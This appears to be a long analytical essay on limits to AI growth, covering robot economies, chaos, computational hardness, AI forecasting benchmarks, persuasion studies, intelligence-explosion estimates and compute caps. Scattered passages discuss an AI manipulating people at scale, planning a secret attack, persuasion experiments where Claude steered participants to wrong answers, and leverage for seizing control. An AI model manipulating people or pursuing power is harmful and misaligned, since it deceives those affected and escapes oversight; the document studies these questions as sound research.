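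Forethought's last stage involves very small machines that copy themselves, possibly built with nanotechnology. Living things suggest how fast such machines might multiply. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, though neither animal can build industrial equipment. These examples show that physics permits fast replication, but they give little idea of when engineers could build machines that replicate this fast and also make useful goods.

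The need for capital is a serious objection to the one-year estimate. Part of a factory's output comes from its human workers, and a robot economy also needs mines, power lines, ports and chip plants. If every dollar of factory equipment needed another dollar of infrastructure, doubling would take four years at present productivity and one to two years with AI's help. Forethought accepts that if one kind of equipment gets cheaper only slowly, it could hold back the rest.

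Materials could also limit growth for a time. Forethought replies that shortages have never capped world output, because people found substitutes, used less or mined more. It adds that the human body is a capable machine made mostly of carbon, oxygen and other common elements. This reply is convincing over many decades but much weaker over five years, because a new copper mine can take more than a decade to open and nobody knows how to build a robot out of the materials in a human body.

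Energy sets a more distant limit. Forethought calculates that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, about 1e16 watts, could run 1e14 robots if each used 100 watts, about as much as a human body. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when it made the estimate. The calculation includes no extra power for the robots' computing. Giving each robot a brain-equivalent on 2026 hardware would add 1,000 watts per robot and cut the number to about 9e12. With chips 200 times as efficient, it would add only 5 watts and hardly change the number of robots.

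Adoption may be slower than either chips or factories allow. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the expected computing served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster or prices fall, many chips will have no customers. Still, in a 2026 survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five American workers said AI now does tasks they used to give to a colleague or contractor.

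### Could one country or company outgrow the rest?

Computing is one of the main things an automated economy would need, and the United States has by far the best starting position. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone there and about 10 per cent to China, its nearest rival.

If growth accelerates, a small lead in time can become a large lead in output. Suppose two equal economies follow the robot path described above, with each doubling taking 20 per cent less time than the last, and one starts six months earlier. When the second economy starts, the first is 1.4 times as large. By the time the first has doubled twelve times, it is about 19 times as large, though its lead is still six months. With steady growth, the ratio would have stayed at 1.4. This is the best argument that one country could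 outgrow the others without attacking them.

The example assumes that the laggard learns nothing from the leader. In practice the laggard could buy robots, copy designs or steal software, and even one robot factory that can build another would be very valuable to steal. The leader also depends on other countries. Factories in Taiwan make most of its advanced chips, and an economy growing 300-fold would need minerals from around the world.

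Land would also limit the leading country's growth. The United States has about 6 per cent of the world's land, so a US economy running on sunlight would run out of room at home while most of the sunlight reaching Earth still fell elsewhere. It could keep growing by using the oceans or space, or by buying or seizing foreign land. Otherwise, slower countries would have time to catch up.

Falling prices could hold down a country's share of world output even if it produced far more goods. Suppose two countries each specialise in one product, with σ at 0.5 and equal sales. If the first country then makes 100 times as much and the second's output doesn't change, the first country's product becomes so cheap that its share of total sales falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. Something similar happened to farming, which now feeds far more people but makes up a much smaller part of rich economies.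 A country that automated only office work could therefore make the rest of the world richer without dominating it. To reach 99 per cent of world output, it would have to make nearly everything itself, including whatever was still scarce.

A company would face all these obstacles and some of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they had 20 per cent and their computing grew a third faster than the world total each year, they would use about 80 per cent within five years. But they rent most of their computing from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which could raise prices or keep the chips for themselves. Even if all the leading developers together earned $1 trillion a year, that would be less than 1 per cent of world output.

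Governments also control the land, power connections and permits that a company needs to build robot factories. They could tax its profits, break it up or take it over long before it made most of the world's goods. A company might avoid this by gaining influence over its government, but then its dominance would depend more on political power than on how many workers its chips could replace.

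## Do some tasks stop rewarding more intelligence?

The estimates so far mostly assume that more thinking keeps producing better results. If the tasks run out of room for improvement, AI could level off long before its hardware reaches a physical limit. That would be reassuring, and it would also make the physical limits irrelevant. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a computational neuroscientist, argues that the world is too unpredictable for even a mind 1,000 times smarter than ours to foresee much of it. It concludes that AI will probably get no further than a very intelligent person who remembers everything humanity knows.

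### How much room a task has

People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence could only draw against a careful player. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) adds everyday tasks such as choosing lunch from a menu, where people already get most of the available value. Other tasks are impossible at any level of intelligence, such as predicting the next number on a fair roulette wheel.

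People had studied Go for more than 2,000 years, but the best players still had plenty of room to improve. Around the start of 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo won all 60 fast online games it played against leading professionals. Long experience with a task therefore doesn't show that the best humans are close to the best possible performance.

AI Impacts points out that even when people already do a task almost perfectly, a machine could still do it substantially faster or more cheaply.

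### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast starts at e and doubles every d days, after t days it is

e × 2^(t/d).

Suppose a forecast starts with an error of size e, and the error doubles every d days. If the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches size E, it lasts d × log₂(E/e) days. Measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely divides e by 1,000. Since log₂(1,000) is about 10, this extends the forecast by only about ten doubling times.

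| Improvement in measurement | Extra doubling times | Extra forecast if errors double every two days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 1 week |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 20 days |
| 1 million times | 20 | 40 days |
| 1 billion times | 30 | 60 days |

Weather simulations currently beat historical averages for forecasts up to about ten days ahead. The last column is optimistic for weather, because errors in small features of the atmosphere grow much faster than errors in large ones.

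Quantum physics prevents anyone from reducing the starting error to zero. Suppose a pinball player knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom (1e-10 metres), and each bounce multiplies the error by five. After 12 bounces the error is more than 2 centimetres, and the player can't tell which way the ball will go next.

Chaos still allows some kinds of prediction. We can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though nobody can forecast the temperature there on a given day next July. Some chaotic systems are harder to predict because even their averages shift unpredictably.

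People also manage chaotic systems without predicting them far ahead. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it, and a building with heating and a roof is comfortable in any weather. Small pushes have large effects in a chaotic system, so someone who keeps measuring and correcting it may be able to steer it with little force. This is much harder if an opponent is also steering the system.

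### Predicting people

Chaos may limit how well an AI could predict a particular person. Single neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in sense organs can behave chaotically under some conditions. Scientists don't know whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty enough to change what someone does. If it does, no AI could reliably predict a person's exact thoughts days ahead, and precise long-term control of that person would be harder.

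But manipulation rarely requires predicting anyone's exact thoughts. Fraudsters and advertisers succeed without doing so, by trying many people or by adjusting to each response. Chaos is therefore a much stronger objection to a plan that depends on one official making a particular decision next month than to a campaign that needs 5 per cent of a million people to respond.

It might also make it impossible to copy an individual brain exactly, but an AI that only had to match the brain's performance could replace the unpredictable details with random numbers.

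### Problems too hard to compute

Some problems have a definite answer that takes too long to find. For example, a driver who wants the shortest round trip through 30 cities has about 4.4e30 possible routes to choose from. If checking a route took a single operation, all the AI chips of March 2026, running at a combined 2e22 FLOP/s, would need seven years to try them all. For 40 cities, they would need 16 million billion years. Computers at the 8-bit Landauer limit, using the world's entire energy supply, would be 30 billion times as fast, but in seven years they could try every route for only 36 cities.

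Better methods have helped with route-finding far more than better hardware could. In 2006 mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points and proved that no shorter one existed by ruling out huge groups of routes at once. Fast approximate methods routinely get within a few per cent of the shortest route, which is good enough for a delivery company.

Computer scientists generally believe that no method can solve every large case of such problems quickly, but nobody has proved it. Even if they are right, the limit would apply to the hardest cases, and the cases people care about are often easier. Beliefs about hardness can also change. Genewein and colleagues note that AI models have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast the work needed to solve one of these problems must grow with the problem's size.

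Encryption is different because its designers make typical cases hard. If a cipher is sound, a superintelligence may be no better than a person at breaking it by calculation. It could still steal the key, find a mistake in the software or trick someone who has access.

Genewein and colleagues include complexity in a table of fundamental limits on superintelligence:

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Physics | Nothing can send information faster than light |
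| Real time | Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately take as long as they take |
| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials |
| Ignorance | Measurements are incomplete and have finite precision |
| Complexity | Some problems need too many operations |
| Logic | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop |

These limits are real, and they rule out an all-knowing, all-powerful AI. But Genewein and colleagues say the limits don't easily show whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as "cure" ageing or simulate a whole human brain. The limits also don't place the ceiling near human ability, and the researchers think a plateau there is unlikely, at least for large groups of AIs.

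### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor think there are relatively few real-world tasks where AI could beat people as decisively as it does at chess. In many others, people are already close to the best possible performance, and chance causes most of the remaining error. They therefore doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

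Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower is better. If an event truly has an 80 per cent chance of happening, the best forecast is 80 per cent, and its expected score is

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

No amount of intelligence can lower that number without information that changes the 80 per cent.

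ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and others from data such as share prices and economic statistics. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model a score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. Lower scores are better, and someone who always gave the eventual outcome a 68 per cent chance would score about 0.101, while 72 per cent would earn about 0.081. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which suggested that they would match superforecasters in late 2026.

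AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The comparison with the best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, so the data are not good evidence that it is less accurate than superforecasters. That system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

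The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment criticizes this reliance on old forecasts in *Not So Fast*. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

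Market questions have a further problem, because forecasters see the market's current price and can score well by staying close to it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on the benchmark and, after correcting for the number of tests, found none that beat the price they were shown. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. This could mean that market prices are close to the best accuracy possible, but *AIA Forecaster* (2025) offers some evidence against that. Its system was less accurate than busy prediction markets, yet its forecasts added information that the market consensus lacked.

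Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the outdated baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same questions during the same season. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of these questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers. The analysis compared the professionals' combined forecasts with those of the ten best bots, chosen by their performance on the other questions.

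| Season | Bot team's average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero means that the bots and the professionals were equally accurate. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did, and −0.26 means about 0.3 per cent less. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

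In September 2026, an AI also won for the first time the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Winning one tournament takes some luck as well as skill. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had doubted a year earlier that AI could compete with the best human forecasters but now considers it close. He works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots.

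These results are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because AI has caught up with trained teams but has not clearly passed them. They are equally consistent with AI being in the process of overtaking those teams. The bots' improvement from spring to summer was too small to be significant, and two seasons are too few to show a plateau. If bots stay level with professionals for several years while AI keeps improving at other tasks, that will be good evidence of a ceiling. If bots repeatedly win by a large margin, that would refute the prediction.

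Even if AI forecasters are no more accurate than human ones, they make forecasting cheaper and faster. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An organisation with AI forecasters could afford forecasts for many decisions it now makes without any.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is harder to test, because researchers can't ethically ask people to seriously harm themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise an earlier evaluation in which participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, or donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly.

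Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing self-interest. People took a quiz that paid them for correct answers, while either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders earned a bonus for success. Claude succeeded about 8 percentage points more often than they did, and participants whom it steered towards wrong answers earned less money. But the sums were small and the human persuaders were untrained participants, so the result doesn't refute the prediction.

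Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) measured what makes AI more persuasive, in experiments with nearly 77,000 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions raised it by up to 27 per cent. Making models larger helped less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. These experiments show that political persuasion still had room for improvement, but participants lost nothing by changing a stated opinion, so the results don't show that AI could persuade a guard to open a vault.

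### From single tasks to winning

A small advantage repeated many times can make an overall win almost certain, even when each result is nearly random. On a roulette wheel with 18 red numbers, 18 black ones and a single zero, the casino wins a bet on red 51.4 per cent of the time. After 10,000 bets of £1, it expects to be about £270 ahead and has roughly a 1 in 300 chance of having lost money. An AI slightly better than its rivals at investing or negotiating could benefit in the same way over thousands of deals.

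The calculation holds only for many independent bets of similar size. Wars and political crises can depend on a few large decisions, and one piece of bad luck can outweigh many small gains. An AI with a slight edge would win such contests only slightly more often than its rivals.

Unpredictability also limits long plans. If a plan has ten steps and chance limits each step to a 90 per cent probability of success, the plan works only 35 per cent of the time, however intelligent the planner is. If the planner can notice each failure and retry that step once with the same odds, the probability rises to 90 per cent. These limits therefore matter most for plans that allow no second attempt, which may include a secret attack that opponents would stop if they discovered it.

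Choosing between plans requires conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if someone takes a particular action. Alexander lists conditional forecasting as a remaining challenge for AI forecasters. A system could match the best people at predicting elections and still be poor at predicting the effects of its own actions. It could also be much better than people at predicting those effects, since it might run many small trials before acting.

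The same ceilings apply to an AI's opponents. If neither side can foresee the course of a conflict, the result depends more on tasks that still reward thinking, such as designing weapons or finding flaws in software, and on who can act faster. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that speed is irrelevant to most work, and that where it matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools and stay in charge of the whole system. That works well for a reactor, where there is no opponent. Against a fast opponent, people might have to let their own AI make more of the decisions. Human partners of strong chess programs already do this, because adding their own judgement hardly improves the program's moves.

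## How much room lies above the thresholds, and for what does it matter?

Forethought's rough note on physical limits estimates how much AI's effective compute could still grow from its level in March 2025. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, and run the factories and robots that make more chips. Each forms a feedback loop, because the result is more capable AI. The table gives each loop's room for growth in orders of magnitude, so multiplying the gains means adding these figures.

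| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | Training efficiency compared with a person's |
| Chip technology | 6 | Landauer limit at 8 bits (ordinary chips alone would give 2) |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | 100 times AI's share of electricity, 3,000 times the energy supply |
| Chip production with the Sun's full output | 14 | A billion times more energy again |

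An intelligence explosion driven by software alone could therefore raise effective compute by 12 orders of magnitude. If AI also designed better chips, the total would be 18. A "full-stack" explosion, in which AI also expands chip production, could reach 23 orders on Earth or 32 with all the Sun's energy. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes the same three kinds. Its abstract gives a range of 20 to 30 orders for each feedback loop, but the figures above support that range only as the total for all three.

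Forethought's figure for the efficiency of present chips is ten times the working figure used here, so chip technology has about one more order of magnitude of room than the table shows. Production has less room to grow than when Forethought estimated that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. At full power, the chips in place by January 2026 would use about 0.8 per cent, counting servers and cooling.

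### Where the software figure comes from

Software accounts for more than half of the 23 orders and has the weakest support. Forethought derives it as follows:

1. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 1e24 FLOP.
2. GPT-6 would take 1e29 FLOP to train, if the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 were as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
3. If GPT-6 then made as good use of each operation as a brain does, its training would have been 100,000 times less efficient than a person's. That leaves 5 orders of room.
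4. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's add another 4 to 10 orders.
5. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

The second step is already out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, when the largest training runs probably took 1e27 to 3e27 FLOP. Measured from 1e27, the gap to a human lifetime of computation is 3 orders of magnitude, or from 1 to 5 given the uncertainty about the brain. With 3 orders in place of 5, the total becomes 7 to 13 orders.

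The further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude come from a 2025 paper by Davidson and Houlden. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, and the brain gets little training for its size, so a machine could learn from much better data. Evolution also searched blindly and had to build brains from living cells. These are good reasons to expect some improvement, but they don't establish how much. In a LessWrong discussion, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson said he had interviewed various people about possible gains, asked them to guess the sizes, and had others review the results. He called the estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the paper's simulations allow.

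Cutting training compute by 12 orders of magnitude from 1e29 FLOP would let a developer train a human-level AI with 1e17 FLOP, which one H100 performs in 100 seconds. A model with 10 billion parameters takes about 6e10 FLOP to learn from each token, so 1e17 FLOP would be enough for only 1.7 million tokens, or roughly a dozen books. No known law of physics rules out learning this fast. But even Byrnes, who thinks a gaming PC might be enough to run a human-level AI, allows up to 2e22 FLOP for training, which is 200,000 times more than 1e17.

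### What measured progress supports

Researchers usually measure software progress by how quickly the computing needed for a fixed level of ability falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a gain of about threefold a year, based on the cost of running openly available models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites twofold to sixfold a year for training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates fivefold a year by combining many tests into one scale of ability and using Meta's LLaMA models to calibrate the effect of compute.

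Two estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10× per year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing so far.

| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Years to use up 12 orders |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* (running) | 3 | 25 |
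| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | 15 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 5 (2 to 10) | 17 (12 to 40) |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2 to 50) | 12 (7 to 40) |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | 7 to 10 |

Ho himself finds the high rates puzzling. At 10 times a year, training would have become a million times more efficient between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. Yet the two models' designs are not that different. Much of the gain may come from better data. Developers now filter their training text heavily and add text written by other models. They can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute.

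Distillation lets a smaller model reproduce a larger model's abilities with less compute, but someone has to train the larger model first. It therefore raises the measured rate at which smaller models catch up with larger ones, without showing that the best possible model on a given amount of hardware has improved.

The other explanation is that some innovations help more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an earlier design for language models. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6 times as efficient at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16. Gundlach and colleagues extended such trends to the training runs of 2023. They attribute 88 per cent of the gains they could explain, measured in orders of magnitude, to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Their experiments stopped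 at about 1e18 FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating by five orders of magnitude.

They also found that gains overlap. Multiplying the separate effects of the improvements they tested predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but using all the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Forethought's method of adding up sources of improvement could overestimate the total in the same way.

Measured progress is a reason to expect rapid improvement for now, but it is little evidence of where improvement will end. The 22,000-fold gain reported for 2012 to 2023 is about 4.3 orders of magnitude, and another twelve would be almost three times as many.

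### Has the search already found the main solutions?

Cannell points out that evolution and human researchers both arrived at neural networks, which is a reason to expect much less room. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell adds that evolution searched for hundreds of millions of years and found similar solutions in several separate lineages. Both searches would have to have missed any radically better method. Cannell also points to video games, where programmers needed only a few years to get nearly everything out of each new generation of hardware, and where a modern engine such as Unreal Engine 5 is unlikely ever to run on a graphics card from 2000.

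The argument works well against a sudden leap, which is what Cannell was disputing. It works less well against a large total improvement, because evolution and engineers could both have arrived at neural networks without either having found the best design. Neural networks vary enormously. The LSTM and the transformer are both neural networks, yet Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from the LSTM to the transformer made training about 350 times as efficient at the scale of 2023.

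Even so, only the brain is known to learn so much from 1e24 FLOP, and nobody has built a general learner that does better. A cautious estimate would count only the 3 orders of magnitude between present training runs and the brain's level. Adding 2 for ordinary chips and 1 for raising AI's share of electricity to about a tenth gives 6 orders of magnitude, a millionfold increase, compared with Forethought's 23.

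### How long would the room last?

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply annual gains of 1.5 times from better hardware per dollar, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down. At that rate, Forethought's totals of 12, 18, 23 and 32 orders of magnitude would last the same number of years, and the cautious total would last 6.

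But each trend has its own limit, and they would not all end at the same time. The table pairs each trend with the room left before its limit, treating gains per dollar as if they were gains per joule.

| Source | Growth per year | Forethought's room | Years | Cautious room | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 3 times | 12 orders | 25 | 3 orders | 6 |
| Chip technology | 1.5 times | 6 orders | 34 | 2 orders | 11 |
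| Chip production on Earth | 2.5 times | 5 orders | 13 | 1 order | 2.5 |

On Forethought's figures, overall growth would fall from about 11 times a year to 4.5 times after 13 years, when production reached its limit, and to 1.5 times after 25 years. On the cautious figures, the first slowdown would come in about 2029.

Money would probably slow production before energy would. If AI investment grew 2.5-fold every year from its present level of almost $1 trillion, it would exceed present world output in a little over five years.

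It is also unknown how much ability each order of magnitude of effective compute adds. Genewein and colleagues consider two extremes. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, 12 orders make AI a trillion times as capable, though it is unclear what that would mean. If each order adds the same amount of ability, 12 orders add only four times as much as 3. In that case, even a large error in the estimated number of orders makes a fairly modest difference to how capable AI eventually becomes.

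### How a limit shapes an explosion

All these durations assume steady growth, but progress could accelerate if AI improves its own software. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analysed this possibility using a number called r, the returns to software research. Each time the total research done so far doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. On a fixed set of chips, doubling efficiency allows twice as many AI researchers to run. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because doubling total research then more than doubles the number of AI researchers, and slows down if r is below 1.

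In the simplest version, where AIs do all the research and never duplicate one another's work, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to gain 3 orders | Time to gain 12 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 13 years | over 100,000 years |
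| 1 | 1 | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months | 27 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 9.9 months | 10.2 months |

When r is 2, the last nine orders of magnitude take only about ten days, so a higher limit hardly lengthens the explosion, though it makes the result far more extreme. When r is close to 1, the limit determines whether rapid progress lasts two years or ten.

Published estimates of r range from about 0.8 to 4. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. Efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading laboratories about 2.36-fold, so

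r = ln 2.5 / ln 2.36 = 1.07.

The 95 per cent interval for r is 0.45 to 2.52. Most of the uncertainty comes from the disputed rate of software progress. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, r would be 2.7. But Ho's tenfold figure is for training, while Tadepalli mainly uses the efficiency of running models, because that determines how many AI researchers a fixed set of chips can support.

Tadepalli adds a second condition, which is that AI must keep taking over the research tasks that people still do, or those tasks will slow the rest of the research. Recent growth in METR's time horizons suggests that this is happening fast enough. The central estimate of returns is 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22), and anything above 1 is sufficient. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out shortages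 of computing for training and experiments.

A limit can slow an explosion long before AI reaches it, because r cannot stay constant all the way there. A fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so one of them must be the best, and returns must fall to zero as software approaches it. Suppose r falls linearly with each order of magnitude gained. If r starts at 2 and the limit is 12 orders away, r drops below 1 and acceleration ends after 6 orders, a millionfold gain. If the limit is only 3 orders away, that happens after a gain of about 30-fold. If r starts at 1.2, acceleration ends after a 100-fold gain with the distant limit and about a threefold gain with the near one.

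Other obstacles could slow software progress sooner. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, described in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that even millions of automated researchers may be unable to divide up their work and recombine the results fast enough. Genewein and colleagues expect some kind of friction to make growth follow an S-shaped curve. Ho still gives about a 15 per cent chance that automated research would produce 5 orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year, which would be impossible if only 3 orders remain, as the cautious figure has it.

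### The leader's advantage and the very long run

Limits also affect how far a leader can pull ahead. Suppose two developers have equal hardware, r stays at 2, and one starts six months before the other. When the leader reaches the limit, its software is about 380 times as efficient as its rival's if the limit is 3 orders of magnitude, and about 340 billion times as efficient if it is 12. A higher limit makes the lead larger, but the rival still reaches the limit six months after the leader if it can follow the same path. The leader would have to turn its lead into a lasting advantage within those six months.

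Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, and a full-stack explosion to spread it across many countries and industries. The room for software improvement therefore matters even if the total room is enormous. If software progress stalls after 3 orders of magnitude, further growth requires chip factories and power stations, and the leader probably has to share the gains with whoever owns them.

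The Sun's full output matters only in the very long run. Going from the solar power available on Earth to the Sun's entire output would take another 30 doublings, which is 30 years at one doubling a year but 700 years at economic growth of 3 per cent. At the 8-bit Landauer limit, the Sun could power about 1e31 brain-equivalents. That potential greatly raises the stakes of who, or what, controls AI after it crosses a threshold, but it doesn't affect whether AI crosses one this decade.

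### Why a fixed cap on hardware weakens

A government that wants to keep AI below a certain level of ability might limit the size of training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that better algorithms steadily reduce the computing needed to train a dangerous model, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit. Eventually a small unmonitored cluster, or even a single consumer graphics card, could be enough.

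Suppose a dangerous model takes 1e27 FLOP to train today. The gaming card in Byrnes's estimate can do about 2.6e21 FLOP in a year.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Until 1e24 FLOP is enough | Until one gaming card can do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6 years | 12 years |
| 10 times | 3 years | 6 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 years | 3 years |

The last column can come true only if software efficiency can still improve by at least 5.6 orders of magnitude. If only 3 orders remain, the training requirement never falls below 1e24 FLOP. A thousand H100s could do that in 12 days, but one gaming card would need almost 400 years. Regulators would have to watch fairly small clusters, which is difficult but much easier than watching every gaming PC. If 12 orders remain, limits on training compute will eventually stop working.

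A cap might hold better than the table suggests if many innovations help only at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme model. Let A be the quality of algorithms and T the training compute. Capability is A × T while A is less than T, and T² once A reaches T. With T fixed at 1,000, raising A from 10 to 1,000 raises capability a hundredfold, and raising A further has no effect. But the paper notes that researchers facing a lasting limit on compute might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

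Even a cap that weakens would slow progress considerably. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while algorithmic efficiency has improved two- to sixfold a year. Freezing the size of training runs would therefore remove about 50 to 70 per cent of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. It might remove more, because researchers would have fewer large experiments to learn from.

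A cap on training runs would not limit how many copies of existing models people could run. Limiting that would require a cap on the total number of chips, and better software would make that cap less effective too. If the efficiency of running models keeps improving 3-fold a year, the same chips could do about 240 times as much work after five years. To keep the amount of AI work constant, a government would have to remove two thirds of the remaining chips every year.
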